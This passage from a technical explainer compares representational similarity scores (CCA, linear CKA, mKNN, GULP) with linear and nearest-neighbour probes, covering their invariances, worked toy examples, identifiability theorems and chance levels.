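Let z be the target, a list of n numbers with mean zero. A least-squares probe uses the weights w that minimise the mean squared error, ‖z − Xw‖²/n. If A is an invertible matrix, the weights A⁻¹w on XA give the same predictions as w on X, because XAA⁻¹w = Xw. The same set of predictions is therefore possible from X and XA, so least-squares probes fitted to each make the same predictions. They also agree on new inputs transformed by A, provided there are more training inputs than features. Otherwise many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the usual tie-break, which takes the smallest weights, depends on A.

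Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² for large weights. A⁻¹w can be longer or shorter than w, so the same predictions can cost more on one representation than on the other. An orthogonal transformation Q causes no such problem, because Qᵀw is exactly as long as w. The ridge solution is

w = (C + λI)⁻¹Xᵀz / n,

and its predictions keep a share v/(v + λ) of the target along each principal direction, where v is the variance in that direction. This share is different for every v, so the predictions for all possible targets determine the Gram matrix. Only an orthogonal A leaves them all unchanged. Even isotropic scaling matters at a fixed penalty, since doubling every activation has the same effect as dividing λ by four.

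In Pair A, the feature a has variance 9 in X = [3a, b] and variance 1 in Y = [a, 3b]. With penalty λ = 1, the probe for a predicts 0.9a from X and 0.5a from Y, so it explains 99% of the target's variance from X and 75% from Y. Without the penalty, both probes recover a exactly.

Unequal shrinkage can also put an input on the wrong side of a boundary. For example, the target a + 0.8b is 0.2 for input 2. With λ = 1, the probe on X predicts 0.9a + 0.4b, which is 0.5 for that input, while the probe on Y predicts 0.5a + 0.72b, which is −0.22. The probe on Y gets the sign wrong for inputs 2 and 3, although an unpenalised probe on Y would make no errors.

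Logistic probes, which turn Xw into a probability, follow the same pattern. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) calls a concept linearly encoded if some linear function of the activations, followed by a softmax, gives exactly the right probability for each of the concept's values. An invertible linear map preserves this property, because applying the inverse map to the weights gives the same probabilities. With a squared-weight penalty, only orthogonal transformations are guaranteed to leave the fitted probe's predictions unchanged. If the label in Pair A is the sign of a and the penalty is again 1, the probe gives the correct class a probability of 0.75 from X and 0.56 from Y. Both probes classify all four inputs correctly, so comparing only their accuracy would not reveal the difference.

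Stopping training early works much like a penalty. Suppose gradient descent minimises half the mean squared error, starting from zero weights with step size η. After t steps, the probe has recovered a share

1 − (1 − ηv)ᵗ

of the target along a direction of variance v. With η = 0.1, the probe for a in Pair A recovers 0.9 of the target from X after a single step, but needs 22 steps to get that far from Y. Rotating the features rotates the whole path of the weights and leaves every prediction unchanged. (That argument is for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight separately, depend on the choice of axes.)

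| Probe | Changes to the features that leave its predictions the same |
|---|---|
| Least squares, with more inputs than features | Any invertible linear transformation |
| Logistic without a penalty, if no linear boundary separates the classes perfectly | Any invertible linear transformation |
| Ridge, or logistic with a squared-weight penalty | Orthogonal transformation |
| Plain gradient descent from zero weights, stopped early | Orthogonal transformation |
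| Lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights | Reordering features or flipping their signs |

The condition in the logistic row matters because, with perfectly separable classes, larger weights always improve the fit and no best probe exists.

### CCA and linear CKA as average agreement between probes

CCA is invariant to the same transformations as an unpenalised probe. Linear CKA is invariant to the same transformations as a ridge probe, and also to isotropic scaling. Harvey and colleagues show that both scores also measure how well probes on the two representations agree, averaged over random targets.

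For a target z, they choose the weights that maximise

zᵀXw / n − ½ wᵀGw, with G = γC + δI.

The first term is the covariance between the target and the readout Xw. The penalty wᵀGw equals γ times the variance of the readout plus δ times the squared length of the weights. Setting γ = 1 and δ = λ gives ridge regression, because expanding the squared error produces exactly these terms. The best weights are G⁻¹Xᵀz/n, so the readout is

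Xw = H_X z, with H_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ / n.

The same steps for Y give the readout H_Y z. The agreement between the two readouts is their inner product, zᵀH_X H_Y z. Now draw z at random, with an independent value of variance 1 for each input. The average of zzᵀ is then the identity matrix, so the average agreement is tr(H_X H_Y). To get a score between 0 and 1, divide by the sizes of the two matrices:

tr(H_X H_Y) / (‖H_X‖ ‖H_Y‖).

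**A penalty on the weights alone gives linear CKA.** With γ = 0, H_X is XXᵀ/(nδ), a multiple of the Gram matrix K. The constants cancel, so the score is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices.

**Penalizing only output variance gives CCA.** With γ = 1 and δ = 0, G is the covariance matrix C, and H_X becomes X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ = Q_X Q_Xᵀ, the projection that an ordinary least-squares probe performs. The average agreement is ‖Q_XᵀQ_Y‖², the sum of the squared canonical correlations. If the widths are equal, the score is the mean of these squared correlations.

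**The sum of both penalties gives GULP**, the distance by Boix-Adserà and colleagues described in the section on whitening. GULP measures disagreement instead of agreement. Its square is the average squared distance between the readouts, which equals ‖H_X − H_Y‖².

Harvey and colleagues' table also includes the effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD), which is the average agreement for a particular penalty on the weights.

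| Measure | Penalty on output variance, γ | Penalty on weights, δ | Comparison of the readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 | Any positive number | Normalised agreement |
| CCA | 1 | 0 | Normalised agreement |
| GULP | 1 | λ | Distance |
| ENSD | 0 | tr(C²)/tr(C) | Agreement without normalisation |

ENSD equals linear CKA multiplied by the geometric mean of the two participation ratios. It is about 0.27 for Pair A and 1.02 for Pair B, whose representations share only the large feature 10a.

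The readout behind linear CKA uses the covariances between the features and the target as its weights. Gradient descent from zero produces these weights after one step, and nobody would normally stop training a probe there. Linear CKA is therefore the average agreement between probes stopped after one step, while CCA is the agreement between probes trained to convergence. In Pair A, with step size η = 0.1, the agreement rises from 0.22 after one step to 0.91 after ten, and eventually reaches 1. In Pair B, where the larger variance requires a smaller step size of 0.01, the agreement falls from 0.9999 after one step to 0.71 after a hundred, and eventually to 0.5.

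The choice of random targets also affects the score. Real labels aren't independent across inputs, since two photographs of the same dog usually have the same label. Harvey and colleagues also give the formula for other distributions of targets, tr(H_X K_z H_Y), where K_z is the average of zzᵀ. A researcher who cares about particular labels can build K_z from them, but the result is no longer CKA or CCA.

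### A high score can hide a lost label

In Pair B, linear CKA is 0.9999 and mKNN is 1 at k = 1. A linear probe can decode the label b perfectly from X = [10a, b] by using only the second feature. It can't decode b from Y = [10a, c], because b is uncorrelated with both a and c, so the best least-squares probe predicts zero for every input. In Y, the inputs with positive b are at (10, 1) and (−10, −1), and those with negative b are at (10, −1) and (−10, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four right.

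The information is still there, because b is the product of a and c, so a nonlinear probe could find it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also points out that when a linear probe fails, the information may be present but not linearly decodable.

Linear CKA misses the loss because it averages over targets, and the shared feature 10a dominates that average. The score therefore barely changes when b is lost, even though a researcher who needs b as a label can no longer recover any of it. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) warns against treating linear CKA as a direct proxy for linear separability.

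CCA gives every direction equal weight, but it is still an average. Suppose two representations have p features each and a mean squared canonical correlation of m. The shortfalls 1 − ρᵢ² add up to p(1 − m), and in the worst case a single direction accounts for the whole amount. For a label that is perfectly decodable from X, the share of variance that a least-squares probe on Y explains is therefore only guaranteed to be at least

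1 − p(1 − m).

In Pair B this is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is the actual value for b. With 768 features, a CCA score below 0.9987 guarantees nothing about any particular label, and guaranteeing 90% of a label's variance requires a score of at least 0.99987.

Measuring similarity by reconstructing one representation from the other has the same weakness. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) measure how much of each representation's variance a map from the other can explain, and take the lower of the two results. Allowing a larger family of maps can raise this score but never lower it. Across their fully connected networks, linear CKA closely tracked the version that allows a rotation and isotropic scaling (R² = 0.937), while SVCCA tracked it less well (R² = 0.650). They prove that perfect reconstruction in both directions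 guarantees equal performance on every task, if the allowed maps can be chained together. Near-perfect reconstruction does not guarantee this. In Pair B, a linear map explains 100/101 of the variance in either direction, but b is still lost.

A useful guarantee for a particular label has to take that label into account. Nielsen and colleagues prove one for the final layers of two models. If a concept is linearly encoded in one model, the error of the best probe on the other (measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is at most

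½ ‖M‖² × (mean squared difference between the models' logits).

The logits are the models' outputs before the softmax. M expresses the concept's probe weights in terms of the weights that produce the first model's logits. The guarantee is weaker for concepts that need large weights, such as those the model encodes along weak directions.

Low scores are also inconclusive about probes. Linear CKA is 0.22 for Pair A, yet every unpenalised probe makes the same predictions whether it is trained on X or Y. Yamins and Nayebi prove that copying features alone can push linear CKA towards zero, even between networks that compute the same function. Something similar may happen in practice. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports two models of atomic structure that represent crystals differently but support similar linear predictions of some properties.

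### Best case, worst case and GULP

Instead of averaging over targets, we can look for the target on which the two probes agree most or least. Harvey and colleagues show that, among targets of length 1, the highest and lowest agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

½(H_X H_Y + H_Y H_X).

For unpenalised probes, the best-case agreement is 1 in both Pair A and Pair B, because a is decodable from all four representations. The worst-case agreement is 0 in both. In Pair B, agreement on b is 0 because only one probe recovers it, and in Pair A, agreement on c is 0 because neither probe can recover any of it. Whenever the inputs outnumber the features of both representations combined, there are targets that neither probe can recover at all, so the worst-case agreement can never be above 0 and is of little use as a score.

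Measuring the distance between the predictions solves this problem, because two probes that both predict zero are at distance zero. Boix-Adserà and colleagues define GULP as the largest root-mean-square difference between the ridge predictions from X and Y, over all targets whose mean square is at most 1. If the root-mean-square difference between two sets of predictions is at most d, their root-mean-square errors on the same target differ by at most d. The reverse doesn't hold, because two equally accurate probes can make different mistakes.

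The formula they use to compute GULP is the one that Harvey and colleagues interpret as an average, ‖H_X − H_Y‖². It adds up the squared eigenvalues of H_X − H_Y, whereas the worst target depends only on the largest of them. The proof that the two are equal swaps a maximum and an average, which in general gives only an upper bound. So the computed GULP distance is a valid bound for every ridge regression task, but it can be well above the true worst case. The table shows both for the raw activations. (Boix-Adserà and colleagues first scale each representation to a total variance of 1.)

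| Penalty λ | Pair A: true worst case | Pair A: GULP formula | Pair B: true worst case | Pair B: GULP formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.073 | 0.103 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

When the penalty λ is below 9/7, Pair A is the more similar pair, which is the same ranking CCA gives. Above 9/7, Pair B is more similar, as with linear CKA, because the probe on X can recover so little of b that losing b in Y makes less difference than the unequal scaling in Pair A.

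Linear CKA does therefore protect every label if the penalty is large enough. Scale each representation so that the squares of its variances add up to 1. The Gram matrices divided by n are then √(2(1 − CKA)) apart, and since

H_X − H_Y = λ (L/n + λI)⁻¹ (K/n − L/n) (K/n + λI)⁻¹,

where neither inverse can stretch anything by more than 1/λ, the true worst case is at most

√(2(1 − CKA)) / λ.

For Pair B, a penalty of λ = 1 on this scale corresponds to 100 on the raw activations. At that penalty, the bound on the difference is 0.014, close to the true value of 0.010. At λ = 0.01, the bound rises to 1.4, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed 1. Even at λ = 1, a linear CKA of 0.9 allows a difference of 0.45, and a penalty that large removes at least half of the target along every direction. For the lightly penalised probes that researchers usually want, the bound is therefore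 uninformative unless CKA is extremely close to 1.

### GULP's record at predicting probe differences

Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared GULP with other distances, including CKA, CCA and PWCCA, on all 666 pairs of 37 pretrained image classifiers. They computed each distance from 10,000 ImageNet images. They then gave 5,000 images random labels from a normal distribution, fitted a ridge probe to each network, and ranked the pairs by how much the two probes' predictions differed on 3,000 test images. At every ridge penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty matched this ranking best.

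GULP had to do well in this experiment because its formula computes the average squared difference over random labels. The experiment mainly shows that the formula still works on new images and with only ten draws of the labels.

In a more informative test with real labels, the same networks processed photographs of faces, and the probes predicted each person's age. For probes with λ = 1 or 10⁻⁶, GULP with the matching penalty did far better than the older distances. For probes with λ = 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², the best version of GULP used λ = 10⁻² and was only about as good as CKA. So a researcher who knows the probe's exact penalty still can't be sure which λ to use in GULP.

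GULP did no better than the other distances when Boix-Adserà and colleagues switched to logistic probes with random binary labels. One reason is that its formula depends on squared error, and no such formula exists for logistic regression. The test may also be at fault. They describe the outcome as test accuracy, and if they measured it against the random labels, every probe would be at chance on new images and the differences between probes would be mostly noise. Harvey and colleagues' framework also covers only regression, and they leave classifiers to future work.

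GULP is also harder to estimate when the penalty λ is small. The theoretical bound on its error grows like 1/λ³ and shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. The error was much smaller in practice. On 66 pairs of ImageNet networks, two independent estimates from at least 2,000 images each had an average relative error below 2%.

### What shared neighbours imply

mKNN does give a guarantee for every label, but for a different kind of probe. A nearest-neighbour probe predicts a yes-or-no label from the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that have it. Neighbours that the two representations have in common contribute equally to both predictions. The predictions for an input can therefore differ by at most the share of neighbours that aren't in common, and on average over the inputs they differ by at most

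1 − mKNN.

In Pair B, mKNN is 1 at k = 1, so nearest-neighbour probes on X and Y make the same predictions for b. All of these predictions are wrong because each input's nearest neighbour has the opposite value of b in both representations.

High linear CKA gives no such guarantee. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, compared different subsets of neurons recorded in mouse visual cortex with the full population. CKA stayed near its maximum, but in one dataset the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when they picked neurons with similar responses instead of varied ones.

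Linear probes can perform differently on two representations even if mKNN is 1 at every k. This happens with X = [3a, b] and Y = [3a, b, 0.1c]. The extra feature adds at most 0.04 to any squared distance, too little to change the order of any input's neighbours, but an unpenalised probe recovers c perfectly from Y and not at all from X. Probes can also perform identically when mKNN is low. For Pair A, mKNN is 0 at k = 1, although every unpenalised probe makes the same predictions from both representations.

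Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, found the same gap between neighbours and linear maps in real data. They gave 16 vision models images of the same 16,384 astronomical objects from two telescope surveys, and compared each model's representations of the two sets. At k = 10, the average mKNN on held-out objects was 0.022, against a chance level of 0.0031. It rose to 0.042 after they applied a ridge regression, fitted on the training objects, from one survey's representations to the other's. Rotation and isotropic scaling can't change neighbours under cosine similarity, and most of the gain remained when they removed the constant from the fitted map, so the gain came mainly from stretching some directions more than others. About 5% of the map's directions were typically enough to produce 90% of the gain.

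A low mKNN score doesn't rule out a useful linear relationship. However, 0.042 is still low, and most neighbours remained unmatched after applying a single linear map.

mKNN can still be a good guide to other kinds of transfer. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, trained adapters to connect 72 pairs of vision and language models. Neighbour overlap before training had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the connected models later matched an image to its caption, compared with 0.63 for CKA. That is evidence about which models are easy to connect, and a linear probe for a particular label could still succeed on one model of a well-matched pair and fail on the other.

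## Whether trained networks differ by a rotation or by a general linear map

CCA treats two representations as identical if an invertible linear map connects them, while linear CKA allows only a rotation and isotropic scaling. To choose between them, we need to know which changes leave a network's function the same and which of those changes training produces.

### The next layer can undo a linear map

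Kornblith and colleagues credit the case for ignoring every invertible linear map to Raghu and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. The next layer computes σ(XW + β), with weights W and biases β. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, the layer's output stays the same, because XAA⁻¹W = XW.
2. Nothing after that layer changes either, so the network computes the same function.
3. A difference that never affects the function is not a real difference, so a similarity score should ignore it.

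The first two steps are algebra, but the third is a choice about what to count. Stopping at linear maps has to be justified, because later layers can also undo some nonlinear changes. In Pair B, for example, a few more layers could rebuild b from Y. Linear maps are special only because a single layer can undo them by changing its weights, with no extra computation.

Kornblith and colleagues object to the third step because a direction's scale affects training and the largest components recur across training runs, as the section on linear CKA explains. Scale can even change the final solution if the network has more weights than the data can determine. Rotating the activations doesn't change the distribution of training runs if the next layer's random starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as independent normal weights.

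Their evidence that the largest components recur includes plots of CIFAR-10 test images on the first two principal components of the same layer in two training runs. The plots looked alike, which would be unlikely if the strengths of these components were arbitrary. Distances between activations are also useful in practice, for example in style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. But the plots show only two components, so they are little evidence about the hundreds of weaker directions, which each run could still stretch differently.

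### ReLU layers have far fewer symmetries

The first step also doesn't show how a network would produce XA. A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, but XA usually contains some, so the changed network would need an extra linear layer that the original doesn't have.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which changes need no extra layer. They look for invertible matrices A that can pass through the nonlinearity, meaning that some invertible B satisfies

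σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every vector x.

For ReLU, three choices of x settle the matter. Let eⱼ be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

- With x = −eⱼ, the right-hand side is 0, so column j of A has no positive entries after a change of sign. In other words, A has no negative entries.
- With x = eⱼ, column j of A equals column j of B, so A = B.
- With x = eᵢ − eⱼ, the right-hand side is column i of A. If some row of A had positive entries in both columns i and j, the left-hand side would be smaller than the right-hand side in that row. So each row has only one positive entry.

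A can therefore only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For a layer of 512 neurons, A has 512 adjustable numbers, compared with 262,144 for a general matrix.

| Nonlinearity | Linear changes that pass through it |
|---|---|
| None (identity) | Any invertible linear transformation |
| ReLU | Reordering, and multiplying each neuron by a positive number |
| Sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | Reordering only |
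| Power, xᵈ | Reordering, and multiplying each neuron by a non-zero number |

None of our three scores matches these symmetries exactly. CCA ignores many more changes, while linear CKA and mKNN ignore rotations but not the rescaling of individual neurons. Godfrey and colleagues therefore propose a version of CKA that replaces the inner product of two activation vectors with the largest coordinate product, max(x₁y₁, …, x_d y_d). This maximum doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, but unlike the inner product, it changes under rotation.

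A transformer's residual stream is different because the weights can absorb any rotation of it, as the first section showed. Without normalisation they could absorb any invertible linear map, but RMSNorm rules out maps that stretch some directions more than others. The remaining linear maps are the ones that linear CKA ignores.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the result for ReLU by changing one layer of a five-layer CIFAR-10 network just before its nonlinearity, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest for 50 epochs. Reordering and rescaling the neurons reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. This doesn't contradict Kornblith and colleagues, who consider rotating activations that go directly into the next layer. A rotation before the ReLU changes which values the ReLU sets to zero, and later weights generally can't restore them.

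But these symmetries don't account for all the differences between training runs. In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another. At most layers, a connection that could only reorder and rescale neurons lowered accuracy by less than about 10%. A full linear connection did significantly better. So separately trained networks mix their features in ways that a linear map can partly correct, even though the architecture has no exact symmetry of that kind.

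### When equal outputs force a linear relationship

For the last hidden layer of many models, a linear map is the only possible difference between two networks with the same outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)).

Here f(x) is the representation of input x as a column vector of length M, and g(y) is a vector for the label y. Image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, where y is the next token.

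Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. Compare the probabilities of two labels, y and y₀. Dividing one by the other cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(y) − g(y₀))ᵀf(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))ᵀf′(x).

Choose M labels y and put the M difference vectors into the columns of L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every x. If both matrices are invertible,

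f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x),

which is an invertible linear map. The output probabilities can't narrow this down any further, because any invertible map of f can be cancelled by a matching change to g. The two representations in Pair A could therefore belong to models with identical outputs. Those in Pair B could not, if the model has enough labels for L and L′ to be invertible.

A model needs at least M + 1 labels to meet that condition. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, which is easily enough. A ten-class image classifier with 512 features in its last hidden layer has too few labels. Its output probabilities determine only nine linear combinations of the features, and the theorem does not constrain the rest.

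In 2020, Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. As they expected, the models were more similar at the last hidden layer than at the three earlier layers they tested. But the four models have different widths and outputs, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. In smaller experiments on CIFAR-10, linear similarity between runs rose with training time, amount of data and network size.

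### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that the guarantee can fail completely when the outputs are only nearly equal. The KL divergence between two models' outputs can be arbitrarily small while no linear map connects their representations.

Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, the label vectors g(y) are arranged around a circle, and each input's representation points closest to its own label's vector. The second model has the same labels in a different order, and the representations of its inputs move with them. If we make all the label vectors longer, both models assign more probability to the same label for each input, so their outputs converge while their representations stay fixed.

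| Length of the label vectors | KL divergence between outputs | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The proof of linear identifiability uses the ratios between the probabilities of all the labels, including very unlikely ones. KL divergence gives those labels almost no weight, so it can be small even when their ratios differ greatly. For a photograph of a cat, two models can both give "cat" nearly all the probability but differ by a large factor in the ratio of "spaceship" to "chair".

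Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in real CIFAR-10 classifiers with only two features in the last hidden layer. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so this pair shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee linearly related representations, but it doesn't show whether nearly equal outputs would. Two features also force ten classes into a ring, and a wider layer might not have this problem.

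They also define a distance between output distributions that compares log-probabilities, so differences on unlikely labels count too. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of linear dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00065 for M = 768 features, and their CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply. On artificial data, wider networks had closer outputs by this distance and more similar representations.

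*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for earlier layers under a different condition. Suppose two training runs have the same outputs, and the layers after the representation change local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The representations then agree up to a rotation, reflection and translation, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Intuitively, if the later layers preserve distances, both representations must have the same distances as the shared outputs. The error shrinks slowly as L decreases, since √(2L + L²) is still 0.14 when L is 0.01. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test. Classifiers seem unlikely to meet it, because they give very different images of the same class almost the same output.

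### What training selects in a linear autoencoder

In a linear autoencoder, an encoder matrix E produces the representation Ex and a decoder matrix W produces the reconstruction WEx. Nothing in the reconstruction error stops the decoder from stretching distances. With the columns of U as the strongest principal directions of the training data, the best solutions are

E = VUᵀ and W = UV⁻¹,

where V can be any invertible matrix. Every V gives the same reconstructions, so the training procedure has to select one.

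Shi and colleagues prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, never changes the matrix

C = EEᵀ − WᵀW,

because both terms change at the same rate. With a single hidden feature, E and W reduce to two numbers, e and w, along the main direction of the data. The best solutions have ew = 1, and training preserves e² − w². If this difference starts at 1.5, training ends with e² = 2 and w² = 0.5. If it starts at −1.5, the two values are swapped. The starting weights therefore determine how much the encoder stretches the data.

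With several hidden features, each eigenvalue λ of the initial C produces a squared stretch of

(λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2.

Eigenvalues of 1.5 and −1.5 in the same run leave one direction stretched twice as much as another. Linear CKA between two runs from independent random starts is then below 1 with probability 1, as long as C has a continuous distribution and there are at least two hidden features. More training data doesn't prevent this, because the upper bound on the probability that CKA is close to 1 depends only on the test inputs and the distribution of starting weights. CCA is 1 for two such runs on the same training data, since both representations span the same subspace.

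Weight decay removes the distortion. With one hidden feature, it penalises e² + w², and for a fixed product ew the penalty is smallest when e and w have the same size. With several features, trained networks can then differ only by a rotation or reflection, provided the penalty is small enough to keep every feature. Tying the weights, so that W = Eᵀ, has the same effect. Small starting weights have nearly the same effect, because C then starts close to zero.

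Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by training pairs of autoencoders on separate samples, and counted a pair as agreeing under CKA if its score was within 0.01 of 1. Without regularisation, none of the 48 pairs agreed at each sample size from 256 upwards, and none of 500 agreed when trained on the exact covariance of the data instead of a sample. With weight decay, tied weights or small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 samples. Under a criterion equivalent to CCA, pairs trained with any of the procedures, including the unregularised one, agreed reliably at those sizes.

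The amount of distortion also matched the theory. The median ratio of the largest to the smallest squared stretch was 4.66 with small training steps (predicted 4.67) and 1.0330 with weight decay (predicted 1.0329). But the count of 0 out of 48 depends on a strict tolerance that doesn't come from the theorem, and a pair with a linear CKA of 0.98 would also have failed. Contrary to a further prediction, the average disagreement had not yet settled at its value for unlimited data at 65,536 samples.

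The finite steps of real optimisers can remove the distortion even without weight decay. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks placed between fixed invertible matrices. Distances between representations are unrelated across most of the lowest-loss solutions, because we can insert any invertible matrix after one layer and cancel it in the next. But stochastic gradient descent with finite steps behaves approximately as if the loss included a penalty on the size of the gradients, and the inserted matrix changes the gradients even though the output stays the same. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the solutions with the smallest penalty have representations that match up to rotation and scaling at every pair of layers, even across networks of different depths. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025)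 reports this outcome for two deep linear networks trained on differently transformed images of handwritten digits.

This proof requires label noise that is independent of the input, and it concerns the exact minimum of an approximate loss. Ziyin and Chuang also note that weight decay balances the sizes of the weights, while the gradient penalty balances those of the gradients, and that the two often conflict. So weight decay makes distances agree in the linear autoencoder but could disturb the agreement in their model. Neither result supports a general rule that trained networks differ only by a rotation.

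### What failed to carry over to image classifiers

Shi and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10. Each classifier had a linear layer of nine features just before its linear output. They compared up to 96 pairs of runs for each training procedure, with 25,000 or 250,000 images per run. Before comparing distances, they divided each table by its mean.

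With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on distances, as the theory suggests. Several other predictions failed:

- They expected neighbour sets to disagree without weight decay, but at 250,000 images they agreed, as the section on nearest neighbours reported.
- They expected small starting weights to make distances agree reliably under momentum, a common variant of gradient descent. Only 82 of 96 pairs agreed at 250,000 images, short of the 92 they required.
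- They expected distances to agree reliably if the linear layers started balanced (C = 0) or small and then followed gradient flow. From a balanced start, 20 of 96 pairs agreed at the smaller size and 35 at the larger. From a small start, the counts were 8 and 93.

To understand the last failure, they replaced the linear layers in each run with balanced ones that computed the same outputs. Most of the extra disagreement remained. It was about 3 standard deviations of the disagreement between outputs, whereas the imbalance left by gradient flow from ordinary starting weights added only 0.54 to 0.59. Momentum also created imbalance, even from a balanced start. The theorem's mechanism is therefore present in these classifiers but explains only a small part of why their distances differ. The experiment also provides little evidence about deeper layers, where nonlinearities separate one weight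 matrix from the next.

### Function, training and geometry

If the question is what the networks compute, the right invariance depends on the layer. Just before a softmax output, two models with the same outputs can differ by any invertible linear map, so CCA is the natural score if there are enough labels and inputs. At a ReLU layer, CCA tests whether a linear readout could find the same information in both networks. This is a weaker condition than interchangeability within the same architecture, which allows the layers to differ only by reordering and positive rescaling of their units.

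For questions about training, such as whether later layers would learn in the same way from either representation, a similarity score can ignore rotation but must be sensitive to stretching some directions more than others. Strictly, it must also be sensitive to isotropic scaling, because doubling every activation makes gradient descent on a linear layer behave as if its step size were four times as large. Linear CKA ignores isotropic scaling, which is harmless only if the researcher adjusts the step size to match.

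A comparison of geometry should ignore rotation, translation and isotropic scaling, so linear CKA is suitable, as is mKNN on centred activations. However, two training runs can have a low linear CKA just because of their starting weights, as in the autoencoder. Computing CCA as well, with many more inputs than features, helps to identify such cases. If CCA is close to 1, the runs contain the same linearly readable information and differ mainly in how they stretch it.

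## Scores between unrelated representations

Randomly shuffling the rows of Y shows what scores unrelated representations get, because it pairs each row of X with the activations for some other input. None of the three raw scores falls to zero. A score's chance level is its average over all possible shuffles. It depends on the number of inputs and, for CCA and linear CKA, also on the representations.

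### Chance levels

After a random shuffle, the k nearest neighbours of an input in Y are a random set of k from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of its k neighbours in X is in that set with probability k/(n − 1), so the expected mKNN score, which is the fraction of neighbours shared, is k/(n − 1) for layers of any width.

For linear CKA, a shuffle rearranges the rows and columns of the centred Gram matrix L. Averaging over all shuffles makes every diagonal entry equal to tr(L)/n and makes all the other entries equal to one another. The rows of a centred Gram matrix sum to zero, so those other entries must be −tr(L)/(n(n − 1)). The average is therefore

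tr(L)/(n − 1) × (I − J/n),

where J is a matrix of ones. Multiplying by K and taking the trace gives tr(K)tr(L)/(n − 1), because KJ = 0. Shuffling doesn't change the size of L, so the chance level of linear CKA is

tr(K)tr(L) / ((n − 1)‖K‖‖L‖) = √(PR_X PR_Y) / (n − 1),

the geometric mean of the two participation ratios divided by n − 1. Shi and colleagues prove this formula and the one for mKNN for any two fixed representations.

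We can find the chance level of CCA by whitening both representations and applying the same argument. Q_XQ_Xᵀ and Q_YQ_Yᵀ have traces p and q, so ‖Q_XᵀQ_Y‖² averages pq/(n − 1). CCA divides this by the smaller width, so the average score is the larger width divided by n − 1. This holds until the larger width reaches n − 1, where every score is 1.

| Score | Chance level | Example with n = 1,024 | Pair A: score (chance) | Pair B: score (chance) |
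|---|---|---|---|---|
| mKNN | k/(n − 1) | 0.01 at k = 10 | 0 (0.33) at k = 1 | 1 (0.33) at k = 1 |
| Linear CKA | √(PR_X PR_Y)/(n − 1) | 0.29 if both participation ratios are 300 | 0.22 (0.41) | 0.9999 (0.34) |
| CCA, mean squared | Larger width/(n − 1) | 0.50 at width 512 | 1 (0.67) | 0.5 (0.67) |

With only four inputs, the chance levels are very high. Pair B's CCA score of 0.5 and Pair A's linear CKA of 0.22 are both below chance, even though the CCA score looks like partial agreement.

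Averaging the canonical correlations without squaring them raises the chance level further. For two layers of 512 Gaussian noise features, it is about 0.64 with 1,024 inputs. Gröger and colleagues report that the chance level of this unsquared mean peaks when the width d is close to the number of inputs n, then falls like n/d. It probably falls because beyond n − 1 features there are only n − 1 correlations, all equal to 1, and dividing their sum by d gives (n − 1)/d.

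### Wide layers and few inputs

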